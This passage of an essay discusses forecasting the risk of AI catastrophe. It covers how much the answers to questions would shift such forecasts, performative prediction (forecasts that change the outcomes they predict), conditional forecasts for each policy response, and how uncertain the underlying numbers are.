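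Researchers have measured a related quantity, which is how much the answer to a question is expected to change a forecast of AI risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI and existential-risk experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Questions scored higher the larger the expected change. The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, which scored 6.34% of the maximum possible value. A question about restrictions on compute, taken from the most popular AI questions on existing forecasting platforms, scored 0.13%.

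Compute restrictions may have scored low because the forecasters thought that restrictions would make little difference, that the benefits and harms would roughly cancel out, or that restrictions would be a sign of danger as well as a protection against it. The scores are also imprecise because there were only eight forecasters. In addition, the measure concerns beliefs, while a policymaker cares about decisions. In the running example, learning the direction of the response would move the forecast by 4.9 points on average, but it would reduce the risk by 2.4 points, and only if the government could act on it.

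### When publishing a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast of AI risk can change the response it is trying to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

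Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% if nobody publishes a forecast. If a published forecast mainly makes governments careful, each point of forecast risk might lower the actual risk by half a point, so publishing 10% would reduce the risk to 5%. If it mainly makes governments race, each point might raise the risk by half a point, so publishing 10% would increase the risk to 15%. The forecaster could keep correcting the figure until it matched the risk it produced, which would happen at about 6.7% if governments become careful (10 − 6.7/2 ≈ 6.7) and at 20% if they race (10 + 20/2 = 20). Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast *performatively stable*. The accurate forecast for the same 10% danger therefore depends on how governments react.

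A forecaster who aims only for a good accuracy score may not choose the stable forecast. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose, for illustration, that the coin would land heads 70% of the time if the forecast had no effect, and that each point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to that chance. The stable forecast is 75%, which makes the coin land heads 75% of the time. But the forecast with the best expected score is about 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast scores better because it makes the coin more biased, and a more biased coin is easier to predict. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) says that accuracy "can be a paradoxical notion" when predictions determine interventions.

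Sometimes no single forecast can be right, because the response to it changes the outcome. Suppose governments will impose an effective halt on dangerous work if a respected forecast puts the risk above 15%. The risk is 5% with the halt and 25% without it. Any forecast above 15% causes the halt and turns out too high, and any other forecast turns out too low. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the same problem in forecasts of Covid-19 cases that lead officials to impose social distancing. It proposes forecasting the outcome separately for each response, as climate scientists do when they project temperatures under different levels of emissions. In the example above, the forecaster would publish a risk of 5% with a halt and 25% without one, and both figures would stay correct whatever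 governments decided.

That works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the responses it lists and, as with forecasts about a pause, nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. The first condition could fail if a frightening forecast also led safety researchers to resign or companies to hide their progress, whether or not governments imposed a halt.

Most research on performative prediction concerns decisions that organisations make many times. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which someone improves a model, uses it and then faces the changes in behaviour it has caused. A bank, for example, can see which of its borrowers default and correct its model. Nobody can correct a forecast of AI catastrophe that way, so forecasters would have to estimate the reaction to it in advance, with surveys or experiments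 on how officials respond to different forecasts.

### Are the numbers invented?

Nearly every number in these calculations is a guess, and there is no prospect of checking them against outcomes soon. Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes that could validate such models are the ones the models are meant to help prevent. Even the baseline is in doubt. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers ran from 0% to 70%. The middle 90% of language models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, but they learned from overlapping text, so their closer agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* argues that uncertainty of several orders of magnitude may remain appropriate even after much more research.

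The calculation can still be useful if the conclusion holds across a wide range of guesses. The three-effect example gives an average of 5.1% with a baseline of 5%, and 46.6% with a baseline of 50%, so the near-perfect cancellation at 10% is partly a coincidence. But if the sizes in the table are right, preventing racing reduces the average risk by more than preventing rushing and leakage at all three baselines. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models because two models can give different estimates of the harm but still show the same measure reducing it most.

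The objection is stronger against the four-way split, which replaces a few guesses with a dozen. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that extra detail is worthwhile when data are thin, because it can give a false sense of accuracy. A forecaster should probably start with the simple version and split it only where there is separate evidence for a part. Leakage from training restrictions qualifies for its own estimate, because chip supplies limit it. A separate estimate for racing is harder to justify, because the evidence for its size comes almost entirely from models.

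A forecaster who includes the response can slip political opinions into the forecast. Someone who dislikes regulation can choose a large number for leakage, and someone who wants a moratorium can choose a large number for added care. But leaving the response out of an overall forecast isn't neutral either, because it amounts to claiming that its effect is exactly zero, which few people on either side of the argument believe. In the running example, leaving it out barely changes the average risk, because help and harm happen to cancel. If the chances of help and harm were 70% and 10%, the average risk would be 7.5%, and a forecast of 10% that ignored the response would be a third too high.

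Forecasters can reasonably leave out the response if they label the result as the risk when nobody responds. The AI Futures Project states a similar condition on its timelines. This label lets readers add their own estimate of the response, which they can't do when a forecast combines the two into one number.
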